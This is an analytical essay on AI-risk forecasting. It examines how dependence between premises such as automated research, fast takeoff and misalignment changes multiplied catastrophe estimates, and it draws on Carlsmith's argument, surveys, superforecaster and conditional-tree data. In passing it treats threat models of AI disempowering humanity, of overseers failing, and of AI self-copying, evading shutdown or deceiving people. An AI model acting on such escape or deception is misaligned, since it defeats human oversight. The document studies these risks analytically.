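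A disaster on that scale would also warn people, which makes the dependence between premises 4 and 5 partly negative. Carlsmith thought that if an AI system killed 50 million people before anyone could stop it, governments might ban research and threaten to bomb large computing clusters. He cited the reaction to the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which did far less damage. Soares agreed that such an attack might change minds, but thought AI systems were unlikely to fail that way. He expected society to waste any lesser warning, and doubted that even COVID-19 would lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith's 40% has to reflect both the evidence that the systems are powerful and the chance that people will respond to the warning.

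They also disagreed about whether catastrophe or survival should be the outcome that requires several conditions to hold. Carlsmith's appendix restates the premises in terms of survival and gets a survival probability of about 95%, but Soares objected that survival in this version requires only one premise to fail. He described an alternative argument in which survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a research community that takes alignment seriously. With probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which he didn't present as his own, the probability of survival is 22.5%.

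If those three figures were separate probabilities, a positive correlation would make survival more likely. The probability that all three conditions hold could be as high as 50%, which would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 77.5% to 50%. Forecasters who agree that a shared cause exists can therefore correct their estimates of catastrophe in opposite directions, depending on whether they think catastrophe or survival has several requirements. Carlsmith doubted that survival needs all three of Soares's conditions. For example, even a research community that isn't especially competent might solve an easy alignment problem.

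### The general factor of doom

Forecasters can also include too much dependence in an estimate. Jeffrey Heninger suggested in 2022 that people may answer many questions about a danger based on one overall feeling about how bad it is, which he called a "general factor of doom". The idea came from a survey of climate experts. Those who expected severe damage and had little confidence in current efforts to limit it were more opposed to geoengineering, although one might expect them to be more interested in alternatives.

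Heninger wondered whether something similar happens in AI safety. Someone who expects advanced AI soon may also tend to expect a fast takeoff, difficult alignment and ineffective government, even though these are separate questions. He had only an impression that people's answers were correlated, and accepted that some answers should be. He recommended answering specific questions independently and then combining the answers into several plausible futures.

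The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that people's views on timelines, takeoff speed and the probability of doom should be strongly correlated. If advanced AI arrives sooner or takeoff is faster, people have less time to prepare, react and correct mistakes. He was surprised that these views weren't more correlated than they were.

Kokotajlo also described how slow takeoffs can go with either short or long timelines, depending on why takeoff is slow. If AI systems speed up research well before they can do all of it, takeoff is more gradual but advanced AI arrives sooner. If advanced AI is hard to build, takeoff is also more gradual, but advanced AI probably arrives later.

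His argument supports links between premises that depend on time, but it gives little reason to think that someone who expects a fast takeoff should also expect governments to be incompetent even when they have years to act. Carlsmith made a similar distinction in his replies to Soares. He thought the difficulty of alignment had little real-world connection to timelines or to the quality of society's response. The best reason he could find for linking them was that some people's general picture of AI might be right or wrong about all three.

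A general picture is a legitimate reason for dependence if it implies something about each premise, but a general mood can have the same effect on the result without being a legitimate reason. If a gloomy mood raised each of Carlsmith's first five figures by a tenth, so that 40% became 44%, his total would rise from 5.1% to 8.3%. Nobody could tell from the total whether he had become more pessimistic or had found a real connection between the premises.

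A forecaster can test whether automated research explains the link between their estimates of takeoff and misalignment by supposing that AI systems turn out to be useless as researchers. Their probability of a fast takeoff should fall substantially, and their probability of misalignment should fall to the extent that it depended on speed or weaker oversight. Their view of whether human values are easy to specify should stay about the same. If none of these answers changes, automated research was not the reason for the link. If every answer becomes more optimistic, including those that have nothing to do with research, the forecaster's mood is the more likely explanation.

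### Four layers of safety

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne start from the ways humanity could survive, which Grossi (2025) describes in *What are the odds?* as four layers of protection. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful (technical plateau), or humanity might ban the research (cultural plateau). If neither happens, extremely powerful AI might have goals that keep it from destroying humanity (alignment), or people might reliably detect and disable systems with destructive goals (oversight).

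This is a version of the Swiss cheese model of accidents. Dung and Mai explain that each protection is like a slice of cheese with holes in it, and an accident normally happens only if the holes line up. They cite Cappelen and colleagues' point that safety techniques rely on fallible things such as human programmers and physical devices. If several protections rely on the same programmers or devices, their holes are more likely to line up.

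Cappelen and colleagues' formula allows for dependence between the layers. They multiply the probability that each layer fails given that all the earlier ones have failed, so the product is the probability that all four fail. But they also describe the challenges to each layer as structurally independent of the challenges to the others, which could lead someone to enter conditional probabilities that are no higher than the unconditional ones.

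Grossi starts with someone who has no idea how reliable the layers are and gives each a 50% chance of failing. The probability that all four fail is then 0.5 to the fourth power, or 6.25%. He objects that the best way to oversee powerful AI may be with other AI, which works only if that AI is aligned. So he divides oversight into methods that require aligned AI and methods that don't, and gives each half of the 50% chance that oversight succeeds. If alignment has failed, the methods that require it are useless. Oversight then has only a 25% chance of success, and the probability of disaster becomes

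0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.375%.

Grossi calls this roughly a 33% increase, but a rise from 6.25% to 9.375% is a 50% increase. The 33% may come from dividing the extra 3.125 percentage points by the new figure instead of the old one.

He then adds a third kind of oversight, a ban on research into powerful AI, which would also prevent systems with the goal of destroying humanity. If there is no cultural plateau, the ban has already failed. If the 50% chance that oversight works is divided equally among the three kinds, the kind that needs neither aligned AI nor a ban has about a 16.7% chance of working. Oversight then fails 83.3% of the time, which raises the probability of disaster to about 10.4%, or 1.67 times the original figure.

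Grossi has found a missing dependence only if the original 50% was the chance that oversight succeeds before anyone knows whether alignment has failed, which is how he treats it. In Cappelen and colleagues' formula, it is the chance that oversight succeeds given that the other layers have failed. Someone who gave oversight 50% after considering that no aligned AI would be available should keep the 6.25% estimate, because lowering the 50% would count the dependence twice.

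Grossi replies that somebody who knows nothing about the layers can't justify 50% once they notice that one layer depends on another. That's reasonable, but his new figures depend on how many kinds of oversight he lists. With ten equally likely kinds, only one of which could work without the earlier layers, oversight would succeed 5% of the time and the probability of disaster would be 11.9%. Grossi acknowledges in a footnote that dividing probability equally among unknown possibilities is controversial.

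His assumptions also conflict with each other. He says AI-based oversight is certain to work if AI is aligned and can't work if it isn't. Its probability of working would then be 50%, the same as the probability of alignment, but he gives it 25%. The 9.375% is still possible if AI-based oversight works only half the time when AI is aligned. Otherwise, AI-based methods would account for all of the 50%, no other kind of oversight would ever succeed, and the probability of disaster would be 12.5%.

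The general point still holds despite these problems, because losing one protection can make another less reliable. Grossi gives an example involving automated research. Suppose a frightening incident leads governments to cut funding for AI research, but a powerful system emerges anyway, mostly by improving itself. Researchers would have fallen behind and might be less able to oversee it, so the attempted ban would have failed and also weakened the next layer of protection. An estimate of how likely oversight is to work "given that there is no ban" should therefore account for whether a ban failed or was never attempted.

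Missing layers could matter more than dependence. Cappelen and colleagues suggest adding a layer for survival stories nobody has thought of. Grossi shows that giving this layer a 50% chance of failing halves the probability of disaster to 3.1%, and that splitting the layer into four stories, each with a 50% chance of failing, reduces the probability to 0.4%. He concludes that no sensible way exists to choose a number for the unknown stories. They might also fail together with the known ones, so even the 50% for each would need justification.

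### A test for published estimates

When an estimate multiplies stage probabilities, readers can ask whether the forecaster judged the later premises assuming the earlier ones hold, and whether the forecaster considered why the earlier ones would hold.

A forecaster can condition on the earlier premises without updating the probability of automated research. In the running illustration with three premises, suppose someone correctly gives misalignment a probability of about 46% after a fast takeoff, so that the joint probability of those two premises is 16%. To estimate whether the human response fails, they picture a world with a fast takeoff and misaligned systems, but they don't ask what this implies about automated research, which they still consider only 50% likely. They therefore give a failed response 45% instead of 58%, and their joint probability for all three premises is 7.2% instead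 of 9.3%.

The right correction factor for this estimate is 9.3/7.2, or about 1.29. The factor of 1.69 applies only to the product of three separate probabilities. Using it here would give 12.2%, which is too high because it corrects for the link between takeoff and misalignment a second time.

Carlsmith clearly judged the later premises assuming the earlier ones held. He also considered some reasons they might hold, such as incentives to deploy misaligned systems. He mentions automated AI development as a reason that correction might fail. His figure probably includes much of the dependence, so the full factor for six premises would be far too large an adjustment. Whether a smaller one is still needed depends on how likely automated AI development would be if premises 1 to 4 were true, which he doesn't estimate.

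The same test can't be applied to the 50% figures in the four-layer model, because they stand for ignorance rather than anyone's judgement about a particular world. Forecasters who replace them with real estimates, or who put their own numbers on Carlsmith's premises as superforecasters have done, could make the second question easy to answer by reporting the probability of automated research at each stage. If that probability starts at 50% and is still 50% after several premises that automation makes more likely, the forecaster hasn't updated on the shared cause. If it has risen to 90%, the later figures may need no correction.

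Carlsmith's later estimate of more than 10% is harder to assess because he published only the total. He could have reached 10% by raising premise 5 from 40% to about 78%, which would fit the stronger link between damage and disempowerment that he was considering. He could also have reached it by raising each of the first five premises by about a seventh, perhaps only because AI was advancing faster than he had expected.

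## What forecasters have measured

Measuring how automated AI research links takeoff speed to misalignment requires seven probabilities from the same forecaster. The first is the chance that automated research arrives and speeds up progress substantially. The other six are the chances of three of the four combinations of fast or slow takeoff and aligned or misaligned AI, first if that happens and then if it doesn't. The fourth chance in each case follows because all four add up to 100%. In the running illustration, where automated research has a 50% chance, the answers would be as follows.

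| | With automated research | Without it | All futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff, misaligned AI | 30% | 2% | 16% |
| Fast takeoff, aligned AI | 30% | 8% | 19% |
| Slow takeoff, misaligned AI | 20% | 18% | 19% |
| Slow takeoff, aligned AI | 20% | 72% | 46% |

The last column is enough to calculate the correction factor of 1.31, but only the first two columns show how much of that factor comes from automated research. None of the forecasting projects below collected all seven numbers. Most measured agreement or disagreement between people, which can be mistaken for dependence between premises.

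### Mixing up the answers to a survey

In 2022, Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk for the paper *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. He asked them for six probabilities adapted from Carlsmith's premises, assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had already been invented. He then used a computer to generate 5,000 synthetic forecasts. Each forecast multiplied six answers, one per question, with a respondent picked at random for each question separately.

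The simple average of these forecasts was about 9.6%. Their geometric mean, which gives much more weight to very low numbers, was 1.6%. Bates used the lower figure as his headline estimate and concluded that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

He also warned that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". He gave the example of a future in which the best route to AGI is to simulate a human brain. AGI's arrival and easy alignment would then be correlated, because the simulated brain would already have human values. Drawing the two answers from different people ignores any such correlation.

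A commenter on the essay at the Effective Altruism Forum suggested a way to test whether people's answers to different questions are related. If they are unrelated, it shouldn't matter whether the six numbers come from six people or from one. Bates multiplied each respondent's own answers and got a simple average of 17.3% instead of 9.6%, and a geometric mean of 2.3% instead of 1.6%. He thought the essay's method might be lowering the result by about half, which he didn't consider a fatal flaw when the uncertainty spans orders of magnitude.

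The ratio of the two simple averages, 1.8, measures how far respondents who are pessimistic about one question are also pessimistic about the others. This is because mixing up the answers pairs one person's view of alignment with another's view of whether people could contain a misaligned system. The ratio isn't a correction factor for any individual forecast. Each question told respondents to assume that the earlier premises held, so the product of a respondent's answers already includes whatever dependence that person believed in.

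The commenter noted that shuffling the answers could remove either an error or a real connection, depending on why some people are pessimistic about everything, and the survey can't show which it removes.

Even as a measure of agreement, 1.8 is probably too high, because the geometric mean shouldn't have changed. When everyone answers every question, correlation between the answers has no effect on it. Suppose one person answers 10% to two questions and another answers 40% to both. Multiplying each person's own answers gives 1% and 16%, with a geometric mean of 4%. Multiplying each answer to the first question by each answer to the second gives 1%, 4%, 4% and 16%. The simple average falls from 8.5% to 6.25%, but the geometric mean is still 4%.

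Something other than correlation must have raised the geometric mean by 44%. Bates mentioned that some respondents skipped questions, and he also approximated the geometric mean of the synthetic forecasts because his computer couldn't calculate it exactly. If these problems raised the simple average by 44% too, correlation would account for a ratio of only about 1.25. This is a rough guess, because the problems may have affected the two averages differently.

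The same arithmetic undermines his argument that correlation couldn't matter much, which he based on merging some of the steps, leaving four, and finding that his conclusions still held. Merging two steps does keep each person's answers to them together, but the geometric mean would have stayed about the same however strongly those answers were correlated. The share of very low-risk worlds, which correlation can change, did fall somewhat.

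Bates also asked respondents directly for the probability of catastrophe. The average was 23.2%, while multiplying the average answers to the six questions gave 18.7%. Among the 14 who called themselves at least marginal experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. These gaps could reflect dependence that the multiplication misses, in which case the correction factors would be 1.24 and 1.32.

However, the 18.7% and the 9.6% should be the same number, because when a computer draws each answer independently, the average of the products should equal the product of the average answers. The published averages may not be simple means, since Bates converted the probabilities to odds, and averaging odds gives different results. In that case, people's direct and multiplied estimates could differ on average even if every respondent was consistent. The direct question may also have made people think of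 catastrophes that don't fit the six premises.

A commenter on *Dissolving AI Risk*, the forum version of the essay, objected that the survey collected opinions rather than objective chances. This matters for the 3% conclusion because a synthetic forecast can combine an optimist's view of alignment with a pessimist's view of containment. That forecast may describe a world that neither of them considers likely, yet it counts as much as any other.

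None of the survey's questions was about takeoff speed or automated research, so it could have found a very strong correlation without providing any evidence about automated research as a shared cause.

### Carlsmith's reviewers

Carlsmith published the probabilities that a dozen reviewers gave for his six premises. In 2023, a writer on LessWrong converted them to log odds, which spreads out probabilities near 0% and 100%, and calculated the correlation between every pair of premises. Of the 15 correlations, 13 were positive. If each were equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance of getting at least 13 positive ones would be 0.4%.

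The writer didn't trust that figure, because the 15 correlations come from the same six columns of numbers and so aren't independent. The writer also pointed out that a low probability of seeing this result by chance isn't the probability that the result is due to chance, and admitted that they might not have included the analysis if it had gone the other way. Cleaning the data required some guesses. Soares had given combined answers for several premises, and the writer split these evenly, which made Soares appear almost equally pessimistic about five of the six.

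The writer attributed this to people using a few general rules of thumb for many questions. Someone who thinks progress often comes in sudden jumps will expect alignment methods to fail suddenly as systems improve, and a misaligned system to become powerful too quickly for anyone to stop it. Someone who thinks societies cope badly with strong incentives will expect companies both to build dangerous systems and to deploy them.

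The writer concluded from this that forecasters usually underestimate the dependence among their own estimates, because they keep using the same rules of thumb even when they imagine that several things they doubted have happened. The writer compared them to a trader who loses money on Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday. That trader should hesitate to bet against the market on Boeing on Thursday, even with a separate reason for the bet.

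That's a good argument about how people ought to update, but correlations between reviewers don't show that any of them failed to. A reviewer with consistently high answers may have updated perfectly.

The table repeats Bates's comparison using only the nine reviewers who gave a number for every premise. It compares the average product of each reviewer's answers with the product of the average answers to each premise.

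| | Average of own products | Product of average answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 11.2% | 5.6% | 2.0 |
| Without Kokotajlo | 7.1% | 4.0% | 1.8 |
| Without Kokotajlo and Lifland | 3.9% | 2.8% | 1.4 |

The ratio for all nine reviewers is 2.0, close to Bates's 1.8, but it falls to 1.4 without the two most pessimistic. A drop that large shows that nine people are too few to establish much about the ratio. The lower figure isn't a better estimate, because removing the people with the highest products is bound to reduce the ratio.

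These nine reviewers' estimates for the two premises in the writer's example about sudden jumps are strongly correlated. The correlation between their log odds of difficult alignment and of permanent disempowerment is 0.93. The philosopher David Thorstad gave the premises probabilities of 0.1% and 0.5% respectively, far below everyone else's, but the correlation is still 0.79 without him. With eight reviewers left, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.96.

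Differences between the reviewers make the premises dependent for a reader who doesn't know whom to believe. Suppose a reader starts out trusting all nine equally. The reviewers' average probability of disempowerment, given that the first four premises have come true, is 53%. But those four events would be evidence for the reviewers who had expected them, and weighting each reviewer by the probability they gave to the first four premises raises the figure to 74%. If the reader updates like this at every stage, the joint probability is 11.2%, so the correction factor for this reader is 2.0. The shared cause is whichever reviewer's general view of AI is right, and automated research may be only a small part of that view.

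Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the reviewers, gave disempowerment a 20% probability. He thought people could correct misaligned systems fairly easily unless takeoff was extremely fast or the systems worked together to deceive people for a long time. His 20% is therefore an average of a higher probability for fast takeoffs and a lower one for slow takeoffs. Readers would need those two probabilities and his probability of a fast takeoff to calculate the dependence, but he did not state them.

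Two reviewers suggested a link in the opposite direction. The philosopher David Wallace suspected that understanding an AI system's goals is closely tied to knowing how to build it. An anonymous reviewer thought developers might need better control over AI decision-making to make AI more capable. If they are right, the same discoveries would bring powerful AI sooner and make it easier to align. The 13 positive correlations don't count against this, because they only show how people's estimates vary together.

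Carlsmith also recorded each reviewer's overall probability of catastrophe, which didn't have to equal the product. For eight of the nine, it matches the product apart from rounding, so it adds no information. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 43.5%, but his overall estimate was 65%, or 1.49 times as high. This gap comes closer to measuring the dependence his six answers missed, since he worried about the multiple-stage fallacy. But he also gave some weight to the views of people more pessimistic than himself, and routes to catastrophe outside the six premises could account for part of the gap.

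### The superforecasters

Superforecasters are people with unusually good records at predicting world events. The forecasting company Good Judgment asked a group of them to review Carlsmith's report and estimate the probability of each premise. They first worked separately, then challenged each other's views and updated their numbers. Their median answers in May 2023 were as follows.

| Premise | Median | Product so far |
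|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI systems possible and affordable by 2070 | 80% | 80% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 90% | 72% |
| Alignment much harder than building attractive misaligned systems | 58% | 41.8% |
| Power-seeking that causes over $1 trillion of damage | 25% | 10.4% |
| Permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 5% | 0.5% |
| Disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 40% | 0.2% |

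The forecasters' median for all six premises together was 1%, nearly five times the product of their estimates for each premise. Someone looking for dependence between the premises could easily take this ratio as a correction factor of five.

The product of forecasters' median probabilities can differ from their median joint probability even without any dependence. Suppose three forecasters each consider two premises independent. The first gives them probabilities of 10% and 90%, the second 90% and 10%, and the third 10% and 10%. The median for each premise is 10%, so multiplying the medians gives 1%. But the forecasters' own joint probabilities are 9%, 9% and 1%, with a median of 9%. This is nine times the product of the medians, although each forecaster's correction factor for dependence is exactly 1.

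Small probabilities make the comparison even less reliable. Someone who thinks a catastrophe very unlikely may answer 1% because it is a convenient small number, without meaning to rule out 0.2%. The superforecasters also gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, but that estimate covers a much longer period and doesn't require the catastrophe to follow Carlsmith's six steps.

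In its survey, Good Judgment asked forecasters whether the product of their probabilities for the six premises differed much from the probability they would have given directly to all six being true, and in which direction. The answers could have measured part of the missing dependence. Because both numbers come from the same person, combining medians doesn't distort the comparison. A gap would still be hard to interpret, since it could come from either a failure to update or a reluctance to give extreme probabilities.

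### Greenblatt's estimate of alignment labour

Greenblatt's estimate in the September 2025 discussion of Raemon's post is unusual because it covers both takeoff speed and alignment. He imagined a company with AI systems good enough to take over all safety research, which kept spending 5% of its resources on safety. He asked first whether the company could align those systems, and then whether the systems could keep their successors aligned.

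Automation helps with the first step in his account. He assumed that AI would begin to speed up research noticeably two years before such systems arrived. Safety researchers would work 2.5 times as fast on average in the first year and four times as fast in the second, so the two years would provide 6.5 years' worth of research.

Even so, in this part of the estimate he put the chance of failure at about 70% if companies allocated their safety effort as he expected, and 25% if they allocated it ideally. He later thought one of the numbers behind the 70% was too pessimistic. He gave no separate figures for faster and slower progress.

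For the second step, Greenblatt guessed that the company would succeed if more than 100,000 of its AI systems, working in parallel, completed 20 years of safety work before capabilities rose by another three standard deviations. The first systems would think about 40 times as fast as people, so 20 years of work would take half a year. He gave a 65% chance that capabilities would rise that much within half a year, before the safety work was finished.

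But the systems would improve during that time. He assumed that systems one standard deviation better would work about three times as fast as the first ones, and those two standard deviations better about ten times as fast. He concluded that the company would need only about 0.05 years, or under three weeks, and put the probability of success at about 80%. If the systems spent a third of the period at each of the three speeds, the company would need nearly six weeks. His shorter figure requires the systems to speed up smoothly and keep accelerating beyond the last step. He called the modelling oversimplified.

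Greenblatt's rule implies a joint probability, although nobody asked him for one. If the amount of safety work needed is fixed, all the failures must come from the fastest takeoffs. If we define a fast takeoff as a large capability gain within half a year, the four combinations of takeoff speed and outcome have these probabilities:

| | Alignment fails | Alignment succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
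| Fast takeoff | 20% | 45% | 65% |
| Slower takeoff | 0% | 35% | 35% |
| Total | 20% | 80% | 100% |

The joint probability of a fast takeoff and failed alignment is 20%, while the product of their separate probabilities is 13%, so the correction factor is 1.54. This is the highest factor those probabilities allow, and it results from treating the 20 years as a fixed requirement.

If the requirement varied, some slower takeoffs would fail because the problem was harder than expected. Moving 4 of the 20 percentage points of failure into the second row would lower the factor to 1.23. If fast takeoffs tend to come with easier alignment problems, as Lifland suggested, the factor would be lower still. Greenblatt agreed that this correlation "isn't accounted for at all" in his estimate, though it would determine the size of the dependence and possibly its sign.

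The table also covers only futures with automated research, because Greenblatt thought that taking over safety work requires more capable systems than fully automating AI research does. It shows how speed could matter after automation, but finding the effect of automation itself would also require estimates of the chances of a fast takeoff and of misalignment without automation. In a February 2025 interview, he put the probability that AI research would be fully automated within four to eight years at 25% to 50%. This is close to the first of the seven numbers, although full automation is a stricter condition than a substantial speed-up.

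### Conditional forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked people how one event would change their probability of another. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks looking for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. By the end, the median estimate was 20% among the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics.

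One of the strongest questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer to one of the top questions was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points for the median pair of participants.

Compared with the sceptics, the worried group expected AI to surpass people sooner and dangerous goals to be more common, thought an advanced AI could more easily kill everyone, and had less confidence in society's response. The same kind of disagreement across several premises produces the positive correlations among Carlsmith's reviewers. It doesn't show whether any participant would change their view of dangerous goals after learning that AI had improved faster than expected.

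The sceptics gave a median probability of 90%, and the worried group 88%, that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant work by 2100. But the sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the worried group's was 2045. Asking only when powerful AI would arrive would therefore have missed most of their disagreement about what happens afterwards, including takeoff.

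The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged that it didn't know how correlated its questions were, or how people would respond if several of the events it asked about happened. For example, it presumed that METR would be more likely to find power-seeking in a world where AI can write and deploy AI by itself. This is very close to the link between automated research and misalignment, but the institute didn't measure it.

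Leaving out such links makes it impossible to combine the answers. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% and would raise it to 10% after learning either finding alone, that AI could build AI or that AI was seeking power. If the two findings always occur together, learning both still raises the estimate only to 10%. If they are independent, both in futures that end in catastrophe and in futures that don't, learning both raises it to about 19%.

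The institute's conditional trees arrange several such questions in sequence. For each question, experts estimate how likely an event is and how likely extinction would be if it does and does not happen. According to *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a thesis chapter on modelling AI risk, McCaslin and colleagues found in 2024 that the resulting questions were nine times as informative as those on standard forecasting platforms.

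In one tree that the chapter reproduces, experts estimated a 17% chance that AI would cause human extinction before 2100. They also estimated a 54% chance of a warning incident involving power-seeking AI by 2050, and put the risk of extinction at 23.4% if the incident happened and 10.5% if it didn't. Weighted by the chance of the incident, these two risks average about 17.5%, close to the original estimate. The correction factor for this pair of events is 23.4/17, or nearly 1.4.

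Other figures in *Context and Theoretical Foundations* are less consistent. It gives a different kind of incident a 37% probability by 2030, and puts extinction risk at 31.6% if the incident happens and 14.3% if it doesn't. The weighted average of those risks is 20.7% instead of 17%. The chapter's version of the figures may contain a mistake, so the 1.4 is better as an example of the method than as a measurement. The 1.4 also combines an incident's effect on the risk with the evidence it provides about the risk. A warning incident could lead people to take precautions that reduce the risk, but these experts evidently thought it would reveal more danger than it prevented.

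The same kind of tree could measure the effect of automated research. Experts would estimate the probability of automated research, then the probability of a fast takeoff with and without it, and then the probability of misalignment on each of the four resulting branches. Each expert's seven answers would be enough to fill in the complete table at the start of this section. The questions posted from the project covered AI-caused deaths, power-seeking systems and deep-learning revenue, among other topics, but not the effect of automated research.

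In another survey, the institute asked respondents to choose between slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. One critic objected that even the slow scenario assumed a great deal of progress and that respondents couldn't choose "none of these". Comparing people's choices with their views on misalignment would again show only how the two opinions correlate across respondents. To learn how the speed of progress affects one person's estimate of misalignment, the institute would have to ask that person about misalignment in all three scenarios.

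### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from each event to the events that depend directly on it. Each event has a table that gives its probability for every combination of outcomes of the events that point to it. Multiplying the matching entry from each table gives the probability of any complete outcome. This is the chain rule, with each event conditioned only on the events that point to it.

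In a Bayesian network, automated research would be an event with arrows to both fast takeoff and misalignment. The network would need the same five probabilities as the shared-cause formula. If takeoff speed also affects misalignment directly, the network would need another arrow from takeoff to misalignment, and seven probabilities in total.

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project built a large diagram of this kind by hand and included Carlsmith's argument in it. Its successor, AMTAIR, aims to use language models to extract such networks from written arguments. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* describes the approach and uses Carlsmith's report as a main example.

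The chapter also contains an extraction error. It lists six premises with probabilities of 80%, 95%, 40%, 65%, 50% and 65%. Neither the premises nor the probabilities match Carlsmith's. The probabilities multiply to 6.4%, but the chapter gives the total as 5%. An error like this can change the result by more than a modest dependence between the premises would.

Carlsmith mentions automated AI development as something that could make misaligned systems harder to correct, but he doesn't give a probability for this effect, so even a perfect extraction couldn't recover one. A language model could reasonably draw an arrow from one to the other, but it would have to invent the numbers for that arrow. Any correction factor calculated from the network would then be precise but based on invented numbers.

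The design of a network can affect its estimate as much as its correlations do. A later model based on Carlsmith's premises let the risk change over time, which lowered the probability of an out-of-control AI catastrophe from 9.8% to 6.7%. This reduction of about a third is similar in size to some of the apparent dependence in the surveys, though Bates found an increase when he kept each person's answers together.

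In 2022, Gruetzemacher compared Bayesian networks with conditional trees and proposed drawing a large network first, removing the least relevant events, and turning the rest into short trees for forecasters to fill in. One of his example trees includes a solution to the alignment problem, a sudden change in the cost of computing, and cooperation between China and the United States. A forecaster who filled it in would have to estimate how likely an alignment solution is with and without the sudden change. The diagram shows the events and the order of the questions, but no probabilities.

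## How large the correction could be

Nobody has asked forecasters all the questions that would measure the correction, but arithmetic limits how large it can be. For two premises with a probability of 35% each, the correction factor can't exceed 2.86, and only extreme beliefs bring it close to that.

### The ceiling

If A is the less likely premise, the joint probability is at most P(A), so the correction factor is at most

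P(A) / (P(A) × P(B)) = 1 / P(B).

The ceiling is therefore 1 divided by the probability of the more likely premise.

| Separate probabilities | Product | Highest possible joint probability | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 1% | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |
| 10% and 10% | 1% | 10% | 10 |
| 35% and 35% | 12.25% | 35% | 2.86 |
| 70% and 70% | 49% | 70% | 1.43 |
| 90% and 90% | 81% | 90% | 1.11 |
| 5% and 90% | 4.5% | 5% | 1.11 |

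Two independent premises at 1% would both hold in one future in 10,000, and correlation could raise that at most a hundredfold, to 1%. Two at 90% already coincide in 81% of futures and can't coincide in more than 90%. As the last row shows, one likely premise is enough to keep the possible proportional increase small. Someone who gives misalignment 90% therefore has little to correct in their joint estimate, however unlikely they think a fast takeoff is.

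With more than two premises, the ceiling is 1 divided by the product of all the probabilities except the lowest. It rises so quickly as premises are added that it soon stops being useful. Adding the premise that the human response fails, at 45%, to the running illustration raises the ceiling to 6.3, while the actual factor is 1.69. With six premises, the ceiling is about 70 and the actual factor is 3.89.

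A forecaster who thinks automated AI research (D) is the only link between two premises can often find a lower ceiling on the correction factor. The factor is largest when neither premise ever holds without D. The joint probability is then d·a₁·b₁, where d is the probability of D and a₁ and b₁ are the premises' probabilities given D. The product of the separate probabilities is d²·a₁·b₁, so the factor is 1/d. Any chance of either premise holding without D makes the factor smaller. If automated research has a 50% probability and makes both premises more likely, the factor can't exceed 2, whatever the separate probabilities are.

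To reach a factor of 2.86 through D alone, the forecaster would have to give D a probability of 35% and believe that it guarantees both a fast takeoff and misalignment, and that neither happens without it. If D is less likely but the premises stay at 35%, each premise must sometimes hold without D, which lowers the maximum. With D at 20%, the highest possible factor is 1.86.

### What a forecaster has to believe

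The next table compares the running illustration with a weaker and a stronger version of the shared-cause argument. All the numbers are invented. In each case, the two premises are independent once the forecaster knows whether D has happened.

| | Probability of D | Fast takeoff with D / without D | Misalignment with D / without D | Product | Joint probability | Correction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
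| Weak | 50% | 40% / 20% | 40% / 30% | 10.5% | 11% | 1.05 |
| Running illustration | 50% | 60% / 10% | 50% / 20% | 12.25% | 16% | 1.31 |
| Strong | 30% | 90% / 5% | 80% / 10% | 9.5% | 22% | 2.32 |

The correction factor depends on how many times more likely each premise is with D, not on how likely it is overall. If D makes a fast takeoff u times as likely and misalignment v times as likely, the factor is

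(d·u·v + 1 − d) / ((d·u + 1 − d) × (d·v + 1 − d)).

This comes from dividing the joint probability and the product by a₀·b₀, which cancels the absolute levels. In the running illustration, u is 6 and v is 2.5. Someone who thought misalignment ten times less likely, at 5% with D and 2% without it, would get the same factor of 1.31. So two people can disagree greatly about the danger of AI and still need the same correction.

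In the weak case, u is 2 and v is 1.33. These values would suit a forecaster who expects a shortage of computing power to offset most of the extra research labour, and automated alignment research to make up for most of the lost human oversight. This forecaster would put the probability of misalignment at 37% if takeoff is fast and 34% if it isn't, so learning that takeoff was fast would barely change their estimate. Rounding each estimate to the nearest five percentage points could easily produce a larger error than ignoring the dependence.

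In the running example, the corresponding figures are 46% and 29%. The forecaster has to believe that automated research usually produces a fast takeoff and makes misalignment two and a half times as likely, and that fast takeoffs are rare without it.

In the strong case, misalignment has a probability of 72% if takeoff is fast and 13% if it isn't, and D occurs in 98% of the futures that contain both problems. This requires much more of the forecaster, who must be nearly certain that a substantial acceleration would turn into a fast takeoff, despite possible bottlenecks in compute, experiments and training time. They must also be very optimistic about alignment in futures without automated research.

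That optimism is the harder part to defend. Many arguments for misalignment, including most of Carlsmith's, don't depend on who does the research. Suppose someone accepts the strong case's figures for takeoff but gives misalignment a 40% probability even without automated research. Automation could then make misalignment at most 2.5 times as likely, by making it certain, and the correction factor would still be only 1.6. A large correction therefore suits a forecaster who trusts human researchers to align AI but expects automated research to go badly, not one who expects misalignment either way.

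Bates's survey ratio of 1.8 falls between the running illustration and the strong case, but it reflects agreement between respondents. If automated research makes misalignment less likely, v and the factor are both below 1.

### When automated research becomes nearly certain

The next table keeps the running illustration's conditional probabilities and changes only the probability of D.

| Probability of D | Fast takeoff | Misalignment | Product | Joint probability | Correction factor |
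|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | 21.5% | 2.7% | 3.4% | 1.27 |
| 20% | 20% | 26% | 5.2% | 7.6% | 1.46 |
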